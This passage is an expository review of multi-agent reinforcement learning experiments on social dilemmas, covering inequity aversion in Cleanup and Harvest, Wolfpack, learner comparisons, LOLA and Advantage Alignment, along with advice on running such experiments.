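Agents in Cleanup eat at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would be meaningless. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that fades over time:

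$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ sets how fast old rewards fade. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.97, for example, an apple counts for half as much after about 23 steps. Every agent can observe everyone's running total. Agent $i$ then learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha\cdot\text{behind}_i^t - \beta\cdot\text{ahead}_i^t$$

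To get $\text{behind}_i^t$, take the amount by which each co-player's running total exceeds agent $i$'s, count 0 for any co-player whose total is not higher, and average over all $N-1$ co-players. $\text{ahead}_i^t$ is the same average for the amounts by which agent $i$'s total exceeds theirs.

The $\alpha$ term penalises the agent for being behind, and the $\beta$ term penalises it for being ahead. (The original paper has a misprint in the last term, so the version here matches the one in *Fairness over Equality*.) Both penalties are only numbers that the training algorithm subtracts from the reward, though Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt. The strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

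A guilt weight of 0.05 sounds negligible. It isn't, because the running totals accumulate. An agent that earns $r$ more per step than a co-player ends up ahead by $r/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, which at 0.97 is about 33 times $r$. Suppose $k$ of its four co-players are cleaning and earn nothing, and the others eat as much as it does. Its guilt per step is then

$$\frac{0.05}{4}\cdot k \cdot \frac{r}{0.03} \approx 0.42\,k\,r$$

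Guilt offsets about 83% of what the agent gains by eating when there are two cleaners, and more than all of it when there are three. Guilt is therefore strongest when several others are already cleaning, which fits the same paper's theoretical argument that cooperation can sustain itself once enough agents cooperate.

### What it did in the two games

In Cleanup, groups of five agents with guilt collected far more apples than groups of selfish agents, but envy didn't help. In the groups with guilt, two agents cleaned steadily while the other three ate most of the apples.

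In Harvest, the team's apple-picking game, the pattern was reversed. Guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, and a single envious agent among four selfish ones made the harvest sustainable by fining agents that took too much.

The formula shows why an envious agent benefits from fining. Suppose its running total is 0, one co-player has 6 and the other three have 0. Its penalty for being behind is $\frac{5}{4} \times 6 = 7.5$ per step. If it fines the leader, the leader's total drops to −44 and the agent's own total drops to −1. The agent is now 1 point behind each of the other three, so its penalty falls to 3.75. Adding the 1 point for the fine gives 4.75, so the agent is better off in the same step. A selfish agent would lose the 1 point and gain nothing until later.

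This policing greatly reduced the group's reward. Each fine that hits removes 51 points from the group, so the agents have to grow 51 extra apples to make up for it. Hughes and colleagues describe the outcome as cooperation achieved "in a grossly inefficient manner". An experimenter should therefore separately report the number of apples eaten, to show whether the orchard survived, and the total reward, to show whether saving it left the group any better off.

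The two games need different remedies because Cleanup requires agents to work, while the other requires them to hold back. In Cleanup, an agent can reduce its guilt most quickly by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the agents that are behind. A fine can make the field less attractive to a free-rider, but the free-rider still has to learn on its own to go to the river and use a different beam to clean it.

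In Harvest, an agent only needs to stop taking apples it should leave, and it is fined exactly when it takes one. Guilt is a poor signal there because an agent's lead over the others depends on where apples happen to be, which has little to do with whether it is harvesting sustainably. According to Hughes and colleagues, guilt also needs several agents to cooperate early in learning, which happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

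### Delaying the signal

Inequity aversion changes agents' incentives and also gives them feedback sooner. An agent with guilt is penalised while it eats and others clean, long before the river fills with waste. So we can't tell from the improvement alone whether the agents had been free-riding or failing to learn.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether timing mattered by delaying the guilt or envy signal. Apart from some extra discounting, agents faced the same penalties for the same behaviour. Delayed guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and in Harvest envy led to effective policing only when the signal arrived at the time of the over-harvesting.

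This is strong evidence that the inequity terms work partly by solving a credit assignment problem. If altered payoffs had been enough, a late penalty should have worked nearly as well as a prompt one. The evidence about the selfish agents is weaker, because the test delayed an added signal rather than the apples, and a selfish agent that learned the connection between river and field perfectly might still have stayed in the field.

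The added guilt and envy terms changed the agents' objectives as well as the timing of their rewards. Hughes and colleagues also placed two agents in separate rooms with buttons that moved or removed apples. Selfish agents never pressed the buttons. Agents with guilt gave away their own apples, although they could only lose by it, and agents with envy destroyed a richer neighbour's apples for no gain. These rooms did not require agents to connect an action with a distant reward, so the differences in behaviour came from their different objectives.

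A cleaner experiment would speed up the feedback and leave the incentives alone. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* mentions that a small class of added rewards is known to do this. In the standard form, the experimenter picks a score $\Phi$ for each state, such as how clean the river is, and adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. An agent that cleans gets points at once and loses them again as the river fills up. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the episode, the discounted sum of these extra points is always $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever anybody does, so no policy gains an advantage over another. If selfish agents cleaned more with this addition, the shortfall without it would have been a learning problem. Any shortfall that remained after thorough training would more likely be free-riding.

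### Exploiting the agents with guilt

Guilt worked in Cleanup only when a large part of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues concluded that such agents are "quite exploitable". An agent with guilt is penalised for earning more than a cleaner but not for earning less than a free-rider, so it has no reason to fine one. A selfish agent can stay in the field and eat while the others clean, and because it learns from its own reward, it has no incentive to change.

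In a mixed group of this kind, the selfish agent's free-riding is easy to predict from its objective and those of the other agents. Its own objective is not enough, because the same agent among four other selfish agents would find no apples to eat.

### Agents with unequal roles

Both penalties compare raw rewards, so, like the equality measure, they can mislead when agents have different opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* tests this with ten deep Q-network agents in a version of Harvest with a time-out beam. Five earn 0.5 per apple and the other five earn 1.5.

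With inequity aversion, the low earners were penalised so heavily for being far behind that they stopped moving altogether, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. The low earners' inactivity came from a penalty they could do little about, though an observer might have taken it for laziness or even admirable restraint.

The same experiment also tested social value orientation, which is meant to encourage fairness by penalising an agent when the ratio between the others' rewards and its own departs from a target. Low earners appear to have aimed their beams at high earners in particular, because narrowing the gap reduced the penalty.

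The proposed remedy rescales each agent's running total so that 0 is the lowest value the agent has reached in the episode and 1 is the highest. Agents also get information only from the agents they can see, who pass on what they know about the others. With these changes, both types harvested actively and agents zapped less. The experiments cover Harvest and a coin-collecting game but not Cleanup, where the agents themselves create the more interesting inequality by splitting into cleaners and eaters.

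Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, object to that split. They point out that a full-time cleaner never receives the reward the task is supposed to provide, and that training on the group's return makes this worse. Their method changes the learning step, not the rewards. Each agent computes two policy updates, one to raise its own return and one to raise the group's average. If the two conflict, it follows the update for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. A cleaner that earns less than average therefore puts its own return first. Their proof that individual and average returns eventually become equal assumes that such conflicts keep occurring throughout training.

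*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) also uses Cleanup to study fairness, combining a fair objective with different levels of altruism.

### Agents that can't see each other's rewards

Inequity aversion requires each agent to know every other agent's reward, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, each agent instead learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same model to its co-players. For example, when an agent sees another walk onto an apple, it can estimate the reward it would have received in that agent's place.

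In the most successful version, each agent also forecasts how much its co-player will earn from its current position. Counting only past apples would make an agent that has just spent 50 steps at the river look poor, even though apples are about to grow for it. The results below are for five agents in Cleanup, averaged over eight runs.

| What agents learn from | Apples for the group | Apples for the poorest agent |
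|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards and forecast | 1,353 | 252 |
| Own reward plus a share of the others' average, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |

The agents that had to guess others' rewards did better than those that knew the true rewards, probably because true rewards make an eater look further ahead of a cleaner than it really is. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating and the group harvested nothing, so the researchers had to choose a weak penalty.

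The last row shows a different problem. In the group with the largest harvest, one agent got no apples and the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. With estimated rewards and a forecast, the two poorest did 51%, compared with 40% under an equal split. A full-time cleaner in the benevolent group isn't exploited by the standard of its own objective, since it gains when the others eat, but an outside observer might still object to the arrangement.

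The success depended on what agents could see. When each saw only the 15-by-15 area around itself, the version with estimated rewards and a forecast collected nothing unless the agents also had a memory. The reward estimates were still accurate, with correlations of 0.98 or more with the true values. The failure came from the forecast, which had to estimate a co-player's prospects from a small view of a part of the map the agent might never have visited. Adding the same forecast to agents that knew the true rewards also ruined their harvest. An observer who saw only the empty field and the dirty river could easily have mistaken this failure for free-riding.

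### How much was predictable

Cleanup's reward function has no term for the river, and a solo baseline adds little. At the default settings of the seven-agent version, a lone agent fails for physical reasons. At the scaled settings, the baseline suggests that agents will clean, but gives no indication that they will clean less in a group.

Equilibrium analysis does better, because a forecaster could have used it before training any agents to predict that they would clean too little and do most of their cleaning when the field was bare. The experienced agents of Willis and colleagues behaved this way. But the same analysis gives little reason to expect a group to leave the river dirty and go without apples, at least if one cleaner can make some apples grow. When untrained agents do that, the difficulty of learning is the better explanation.

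The two-agent results allow a rough estimate of how much each cause contributes. Selfish pairs collected 0.12 apples per step, and the best pairs collected 0.31. Sharing the reward removed the conflict of interest and raised the harvest to 0.18, which closes about a third of the gap. The remaining two-thirds would then come from poor learning and coordination. The true share due to incentives could be larger, because the lazy agent problem may have held back the pairs with a shared reward, or smaller, because faster feedback may have helped them. Incentives should also matter more with five agents than with two, because a cleaner keeps a smaller part of what it produces.

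As with the territories in the orchard, all the agents had the same objective, so nobody could have predicted from it which of them would end up cleaning. In the five-agent groups that divided the work most unequally, the roles formed early in training and didn't change afterwards.

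## Keeping the reward fixed and changing the learner

If agents in Cleanup failed partly because cleaning is hard to discover, another learner might behave differently in the same game with the same reward. Leibo and colleagues tested this in Gathering and in a second game, Wolfpack, where cooperating is the harder behaviour to learn.

### Wolfpack

Two agents, the wolves, chase a prey around a grid. The hunt ends when either wolf touches it. If the other wolf is within the capture radius (a set distance from the prey), both get a team reward. Otherwise the wolf that made the catch gets a smaller reward and its partner gets nothing. The idea is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, whereas two can guard it.

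Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the bonus for a joint capture. They measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves per capture, so 0 means the wolves made every capture together and 1 means they made every capture alone. Wolves captured together more often when the bonus or the radius was larger.

The result for the bonus is more convincing than the result for the radius, because with a larger radius even a partner moving at random would count as present more often. Some of the increase with radius may therefore involve no change in behaviour. Scoring all captures with one fixed radius would remove this problem.

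The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. In one, they found each other first and then hunted as a pair. In the other, a wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived.

Leibo and colleagues took cooperating policies from wolves trained with a large radius and bonus, and defecting policies from wolves trained with a small radius and bonus. The resulting payoff matrices included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken games and Stag Hunts, whereas the dilemmas in Gathering were mostly Prisoner's Dilemmas.

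The two ways of cooperating may help explain the variety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first wolf reaches the prey after 10 steps, the second arrives 20 steps later, and each is equally likely to be first. Wolves that meet before hunting also need 30 steps. A lone capture is worth 1. The table gives a wolf's average reward per 10 steps, with R, T, S and P as before.

| Joint capture, reward to each wolf | How cooperators cooperate | R | T | S | P | Game |
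|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | Wait at the prey | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.50 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.75 | Meet first | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2.5 | Wait at the prey | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | Chicken |
| 2.5 | Meet first | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 4 | Wait at the prey | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | No dilemma |
| 4 | Meet first | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | Stag Hunt |

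A wolf that waits still gains from a selfish partner, because the partner eventually comes for the prey and both are then within the radius. A large enough bonus therefore eliminates fear. A wolf that goes looking for a selfish partner catches nothing, so fear remains however large the bonus is. The type of dilemma therefore depends on which form of cooperation the agents learn, even though the reward rule is the same.

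### Network size, patience and stored experience

Leibo and colleagues then varied the learners, comparing two network sizes, several discount factors, and two sizes of the batch, the store of recent experience from which a deep Q-network learns. They measured beam use in Gathering and lone captures in Wolfpack.

| Change to the learner | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
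| Larger network | More | Less |
| Higher discount factor (more patience) | More | More |
| Larger batch of experience | Less | Less |

They attribute the effect of network size to larger networks being better able to learn the harder behaviour in each game, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to track and hit a moving target. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, but a cooperating wolf must take account of where its partner is.

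The batch held either 100,000 or 1,000,000 steps (100 or 1,000 episodes). A larger batch gives an agent more experience of its co-player's behaviour. Leibo and colleagues argue that this helps agents in Gathering learn to dodge more than it helps them learn to aim, so tagging becomes less effective, and that it helps wolves learn to coordinate. Alternatively, a larger batch may make agents slower to react, because more of the data shows how the co-player behaved hundreds of episodes ago. Longer training would help separate the two explanations, because a difference caused only by slower reactions should eventually disappear.

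Difficulty explains the effect of patience less well. In Gathering, patience probably matters because the reward for tagging comes late. An apple picked 25 steps after a hit counts for 78% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 7% at 0.9. In Wolfpack, patient wolves cooperated less, even though waiting for a partner delays the reward and a patient wolf should mind the delay less. Leibo and colleagues offer no explanation. Perhaps a longer horizon makes coordination harder to learn, because each value estimate then depends on more of the partner's future behaviour, but nobody tested this in Wolfpack.

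Because the discount factor is part of the objective, only the network and batch experiments changed the learner alone.

### The same matrix, opposite lessons

Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, but agents with larger networks are more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. An experimenter who studied only one of the games would therefore draw the wrong general conclusion about network size. The payoff matrix doesn't show this difference because it contains only the payoffs of finished policies, not how hard they were to learn.

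Leibo and colleagues compared network sizes across a range of bonuses, but Wolfpack's payoff matrix varies between settings. A stricter test would use only settings where both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas. The researchers also don't report the number of runs, and they inferred how hard each behaviour is from the games' rules instead of measuring it.

An experimenter could fairly easily measure how hard each behaviour is to learn by training single agents of each network size against a scripted rival or with a scripted hunting partner, and counting the steps they need. These counts could also be used to forecast the effect of network size before any group training. The scripted partner is necessary because a wolf without a partner can only hunt alone. Equilibrium analysis couldn't replace these measurements, since it normally ignores how agents learn.

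### Comparing algorithms

Changing the whole algorithm is a stronger test than changing one setting. Caftory and colleagues found that, in the orchard, deep Q-networks recovered from over-harvesting, but PPO agents with the same reward never did.

The largest set of comparisons comes from SocialJax, the collection of nine games by Guo and colleagues. Most of these comparisons change the reward along with the algorithm, so they can't isolate the effect of the learner. Three of the methods, however, all train agents for the good of the team:

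- Independent PPO with a common reward, where each agent learns separately from the team's total.
- MAPPO, where the network that estimates future reward sees every agent's observations during training.
- Value decomposition networks (VDN), which estimate the value of the team's joint action as a sum of one value per agent.

The ranking of the algorithms changed from game to game. MAPPO did well in Cleanup but worse than independent PPO in the partnership version of the orchard and in Gift Refinement. In Gift Refinement, agents collect tokens and can cash them in or give them away, and each token given away becomes three. On tokens received, PPO agents with a common reward scored 28, MAPPO agents 20 and VDN agents 0.01. PPO agents rewarded only for their own tokens scored 0.03.

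So the VDN agents gave away as little as selfish agents did, although their objective was the team's reward and each gift could have tripled it. An observer might have called them selfish. Guo and colleagues attribute VDN's weakness in the harder games to its use of a sum, which can't represent complicated interactions between agents.

These experiments compare complete set-ups rather than algorithms alone. In the listed settings for Cleanup, PPO collects 256,000 steps of play before each round of updates and MAPPO only 400, and their learning rates also differ. Either difference could affect the result. Having PPO agents share a single network, rather than giving each its own, made no visible difference.

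### When the rule or the starting point selects the outcome

In very small games, researchers can write the learning process as equations, which makes the comparison cleaner. In *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018) assumed that agents gather unlimited experience between updates. This removes chance, so the same starting point always leads to the same result.

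One of their games has two states. In the first, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection 2. In the second, these payoffs are 4 and 1. In both, a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 0. If the players choose differently, the game switches to the other state with a probability of 90%. If they choose alike, it switches with a probability of 10%. The players do best by taking turns, so that each exploits the other in one state and averages 5. (The game therefore fails the condition 2R > T + S, and Barfuss and colleagues describe it as more a problem of coordination than of cooperation.)

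They ran three learning rules from the same two starting points. Q-learners ended with average rewards clearly below 5. Learners using SARSA, which estimates future reward from the action the agent will actually take instead of the best available one, averaged almost 5 from both starting points. Actor-critic learners took turns perfectly from one starting point, but from the other they ended in permanent defection, which averages 1.5. The payoffs and the discount factor were the same in every case.

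Tiny differences at the start can matter too. When both agents began by choosing each action exactly half the time, they didn't come close to taking turns under any of the three rules. With starting probabilities of 51% and 49%, they came close under all three, provided they were patient enough. Two identical learners with identical starting points and no chance events must always do the same thing, so they can't take different roles.

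Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents remember the last round. When agents rarely explore, only three strategies can be stable if both agents use them:

- **All-Defect** always defects.
- **Grim Trigger** cooperates only after a round in which both cooperated, so one mistake usually ends cooperation for a long time.
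- **Win-Stay, Lose-Shift** cooperates after any round in which both made the same choice, so the agents recover from a mistake within two rounds.

Patience helps agents cooperate here. In one version, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0 and exploiting a cooperator 1.5. Against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, an agent that defects once gets 1.5, then 0 in the next round, and then cooperation resumes. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 1 in each of those two rounds. Cooperating is better if

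$$1 + \gamma > 1.5, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma > 0.5$$

With 1% random actions, their exact formula gives about 0.51. Patience had the opposite effect in Gathering because the delayed reward there came from tagging, not from cooperating as it does here. Experimenters can't predict whether far-sighted agents will be more or less cooperative without checking which behaviour is rewarded later.

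Even patient agents don't always reach the cooperative equilibrium. Barfuss and Meylahn gave agents random initial estimates and used deterministic learning equations. At most 40 to 50% of these starting points led to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. When agents learned from finite, noisy samples, the share rose above 80%. They hypothesize that random fluctuations push agents out of the less stable strategies more easily than out of the cooperative one. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) describes a related case in which the initial estimates determine which player changes strategy first, and therefore which equilibrium the pair reaches.

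Someone who knew the reward, the game and the algorithm could therefore give the probability of cooperation. To predict what a particular pair of agents would do, they would also need to know the agents' initial estimates and, if learning was noisy, the random events that occurred during it.

### Learning that never settles

All of this assumes that learning converges. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies two Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds, and they choose an action more often the higher its estimated value. Earlier mathematical models predicted that such agents would settle within a few hundred steps into defecting most of the time.

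Simulated agents behaved differently when the discount factor was 0.8. In one run, they started with cooperation probabilities of 90% and 70% and soon seemed to settle on mutual cooperation. After about two million steps cooperation collapsed, and the agents eventually entered a cycle that continued indefinitely.

The cause is that a Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it just took:

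1. Suppose agent 2 defects almost all the time. Its estimate for defecting is up to date, but it rarely tries cooperating, so that estimate is too low.
2. Agent 1 adjusts to this partner. Its estimates approach 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating, and at that difference it cooperates about 27% of the time.
3. Agent 2's occasional attempts at cooperation slowly raise its estimate, and it begins to cooperate more often.
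4. Both of agent 1's actions now earn more. It defects more often than it cooperates, so its estimate for defecting rises first, and it almost stops cooperating.
5. The agents have swapped roles, and the process repeats.

Long periods of apparent cooperation have a similar cause. Agents that nearly always cooperate rarely try defecting, so they are slow to learn that it yields more reward.

Goll and colleagues found that, at the exploration setting they used for these runs, the cycle appears when the discount factor rises above about 0.75. Below that, the agents eventually settle. The discount factor determines whether learning converges even though it can't change which action is better in this game, because without memory a choice now has no effect on how the other agent's current policy will respond later. An equilibrium analysis would therefore predict mutual defection at every discount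 factor.

Learning can also cycle in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random two-player games with 50 possible moves. Depending on the game, learning reached a fixed point, cycled, or was chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow until long-range prediction is impossible. Learning tended to settle when one player's gain was the other's loss and the players soon forgot old payoffs, but tended not to when payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. A forecaster can therefore predict fairly well whether behaviour will settle, even when they can't predict the behaviour itself. These players updated their estimates for every move, including moves they had not made, so the conditions under which learning settles may differ for agents that learn only from the moves they make.

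In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) study a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with memory in which agents keep exploring at a constant rate. Because these agents move between cooperation and defection indefinitely, the paper measures the share of time they spend in each strategy. An agent changes its behaviour when chance reverses the order of its estimates for two actions, which is less likely when the estimates are far apart. Meylahn and Schäfer compared these gaps to derive a rule for when agents spend more time cooperating than defecting. The rule matched their simulations well, scoring 0.85 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect classification.

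### Running the check

An experimenter should start with repeated runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial network weights and the chance events. If 40% of runs would end in cooperation, the chance of seeing no cooperative run is 22% with three runs and less than 1% with ten. Agreement between a few runs is also weak evidence. If five out of five runs end in conflict, the true share of peaceful runs could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With twenty out of twenty, the limit is 14%. Barfuss and Meylahn could use 1,000 random starting points because their game was tiny.

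The experimenter should plot the runs separately. If half the groups cooperate fully and half don't cooperate at all, the average suggests moderate cooperation, which no group showed. Likewise, "phases" seen in a single run may have arisen by chance.

The second algorithm should come from a different family, for example PPO if the first is a deep Q-network, with the same reward and discount factor and a similar amount of tuning. If the two produce different results, "self-interested agents destroy the commons" is too broad a claim, and the experimenter should name the learner in the conclusion. Readers should also check whether one algorithm was trained on a team reward and the other on an individual one, since the reward could then explain the difference.

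Patience can be varied with discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.997, which correspond to horizons of roughly 10, 100 and 330 steps. For capacity, three network sizes are a reasonable minimum, and each should first be tested with a scripted partner to confirm that it can learn both the cooperative and the selfish behaviour. Otherwise, peaceful agents may simply be bad at fighting. Claims that more capable agents are more aggressive, or more cooperative, are especially doubtful when they come from one game, because capacity had opposite effects in Gathering and Wolfpack.

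Changing one thing at a time keeps the number of runs down. A default set-up, two more algorithms, two more discount factors and two more network sizes make seven conditions, or 70 runs with ten seeds each. In the simpler SocialJax games, a billion steps take less than 3 hours on one graphics processor, so all 70 runs would take about nine days. Guo and colleagues estimate that a run of that length in Melting Pot would take about 150 hours with one common training library and 1,300 hours with another, which may be one reason older papers report so few runs.

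Some runs should continue long after the curves flatten, because cooperation that looks stable may not last. Goll and colleagues' two Q-learners would have looked like stable cooperators at any point in their first million steps.

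## Keeping the reward fixed and changing the partners

Changing every agent's learning algorithm also changes every agent's partners. The PPO agents that never recovered from over-harvesting the orchard played with other PPO agents, so their co-players may explain part of the difference between them and the deep Q-network agents. A cleaner test keeps one agent's reward and learning rule fixed and changes only the other agents.

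### Partners from another training run

The smallest change is to replace the partner with one that trained in the same way from a different random seed. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with pairs of independent learners. They repeated each experiment with several seeds, then let player 1 from every run play with player 2 from every run. The results form a square table, the joint-policy correlation matrix, with the pairs that trained together on its diagonal. If $\bar{D}$ is the average combined return of those pairs and $\bar{O}$ the average for all other pairs, the share of the return that agents lose with a stranger is

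$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

In Laser Tag, an agent gets 1 point for hitting its rival twice with a beam, and the rival is sent back to a starting point. The team's version of Gathering has apples but no tagging. In Pathfind, both agents get a point when both reach their destinations.

| Game | Return with training partner | Return with stranger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
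| Laser Tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser Tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering without tagging | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The two returns for the middle map imply a loss of 60.7%, so one of the three figures is probably a misprint.)

On the smallest map, agents could see almost everything but still lost a third of their return when paired with a partner from a separate, identical experiment. Lanctot and colleagues call this overfitting, because each policy fits the behavior of one particular partner. Agents lost almost nothing in the two games where they could largely ignore each other. That doesn't rule out overfitting in the Gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, where agents can tag each other.

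In Laser Tag, a tag takes no points from the target and the totals only count the tags the pair landed, so the lost return isn't lost cooperation. But the same effect could distort a payoff matrix estimated from trained policies. If the payoff for mutual cooperation comes from agents that trained together, and the payoff for a lone cooperator comes from a meeting with an agent it didn't train with, some of the difference may reflect unfamiliarity rather than exploitation. Pairing cooperators from different training runs would show how much.

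Training each agent to respond to a mixture of other policies reduced the losses in Laser Tag to between 5.5% and 15%.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

An independent learner treats its partner as fixed scenery. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed a learner, LOLA, that takes account of how its own behaviour will change the partner's next update. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ the agents' expected returns. LOLA works as follows:

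1. Agent 1 predicts the partner's next learning step, assuming that the partner simply climbs its own return: $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
2. It estimates its own return after that step: $V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V^1 + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_{\theta_2} V^1$.
3. It changes its own policy to raise this estimate, with a step size of $\delta$:

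$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V^1 + \delta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta_2} V^1\bigr)^\top \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V^2$$

Without the last term, this update is ordinary independent learning. The factor $\nabla_{\theta_2} V^1$ gives the changes in the partner's policy that would benefit agent 1. The factor $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V^2$ gives the effect of agent 1's policy on the direction in which the partner learns. Together they push agent 1 towards behaviour that teaches the partner to act in agent 1's interest.

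In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known behaviour of this kind is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator, with a discount factor of 0.96. If agent 1 always defects, its partner loses 1 point by cooperating and gains nothing later, so it learns to defect. If agent 1 plays tit-for-tat, a partner that defects once gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, when it cooperates again and agent 1 retaliates. After discounting, the net loss is $2 \times 0.96 - 1 = 0.92$, so the partner learns to cooperate.

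Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind, and each agent remembered only the last round. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round and independent learners −1.98, which means the independent learners defected almost every round. The agents' play matched tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time with LOLA and 20.8% without it. The 20.8% can't mean that a fifth of the independent pairs cooperated, because their average would then have been about −1.8.

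Because this comparison changes both agents' learning rule, only the mixed pairs can isolate the partner's effect. The table gives the row agent's average reward per round, from a separate set of runs.

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns independently | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| Agent uses LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

In the top row, the agent's reward and learning rule stay the same. It does better with a LOLA partner, although the partner earns more than it does (−1.28). LOLA earns more whichever rule the partner uses, so there is neither greed nor fear, and the choice between the two learning rules isn't itself a social dilemma here. A more elaborate version of LOLA, which assumes its partner uses LOLA, earned −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that an ordinary LOLA agent earned in the same position.

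LOLA requires agent 1 to know its partner's exact parameters. In the Coin Game, each of two agents has its own colour. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, whereas independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had to estimate their partner's parameters from its behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

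The method also assumes that the partner learns naively, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent learns as if it could shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA can even move agents away from a stable outcome they have reached.

### Advantage Alignment

A later method reaches similar behaviour without simulating the partner's updates. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, start from the ordinary policy gradient, which makes an action more likely the greater its advantage, meaning its return above what the agent expected. Their method replaces agent 1's advantage $A^1_t$ with

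$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

The sum in brackets is a record of how well the game has gone for agent 1 so far, with recent steps counting most. $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage at the current step, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the extra term. Its sign has a simple reading:

| How the game has gone for agent 1 | The action helps the partner | The action hurts the partner |
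|---|---|---|
| Well | More likely | Less likely |
| Badly | Less likely | More likely |

In an invented example, suppose cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for its partner, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the only earlier advantage was +1 in the last step, the record is 0.9 and the new advantage is $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.31$, so cooperation becomes more likely. If that earlier advantage was −1 instead, the new advantage is −1.31 and cooperation becomes less likely. The agent still has only its own reward, but its update now favours reciprocating both help and harm.

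The derivation assumes that each agent tries to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often when it expects a higher return from it. In training, the algorithm also uses the partner's rewards to estimate the partner's advantages. It therefore needs less information than LOLA, but more than an independent learner would have.

Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, because every action an agent still uses there has an advantage of zero. They present this as a guarantee of stability. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term can't move agents away from it once they have settled exactly there, and can only help earlier in training.

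Agents trained with Advantage Alignment behaved much like tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The most informative comparison comes from a bargaining game in which two agents bid for items they value differently. Selfish PPO agents bid high for everything and did badly against each other. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well together but kept cooperating even when selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and resisted a partner that always bid high.

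*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same update to language models.

### Learning from a varied population

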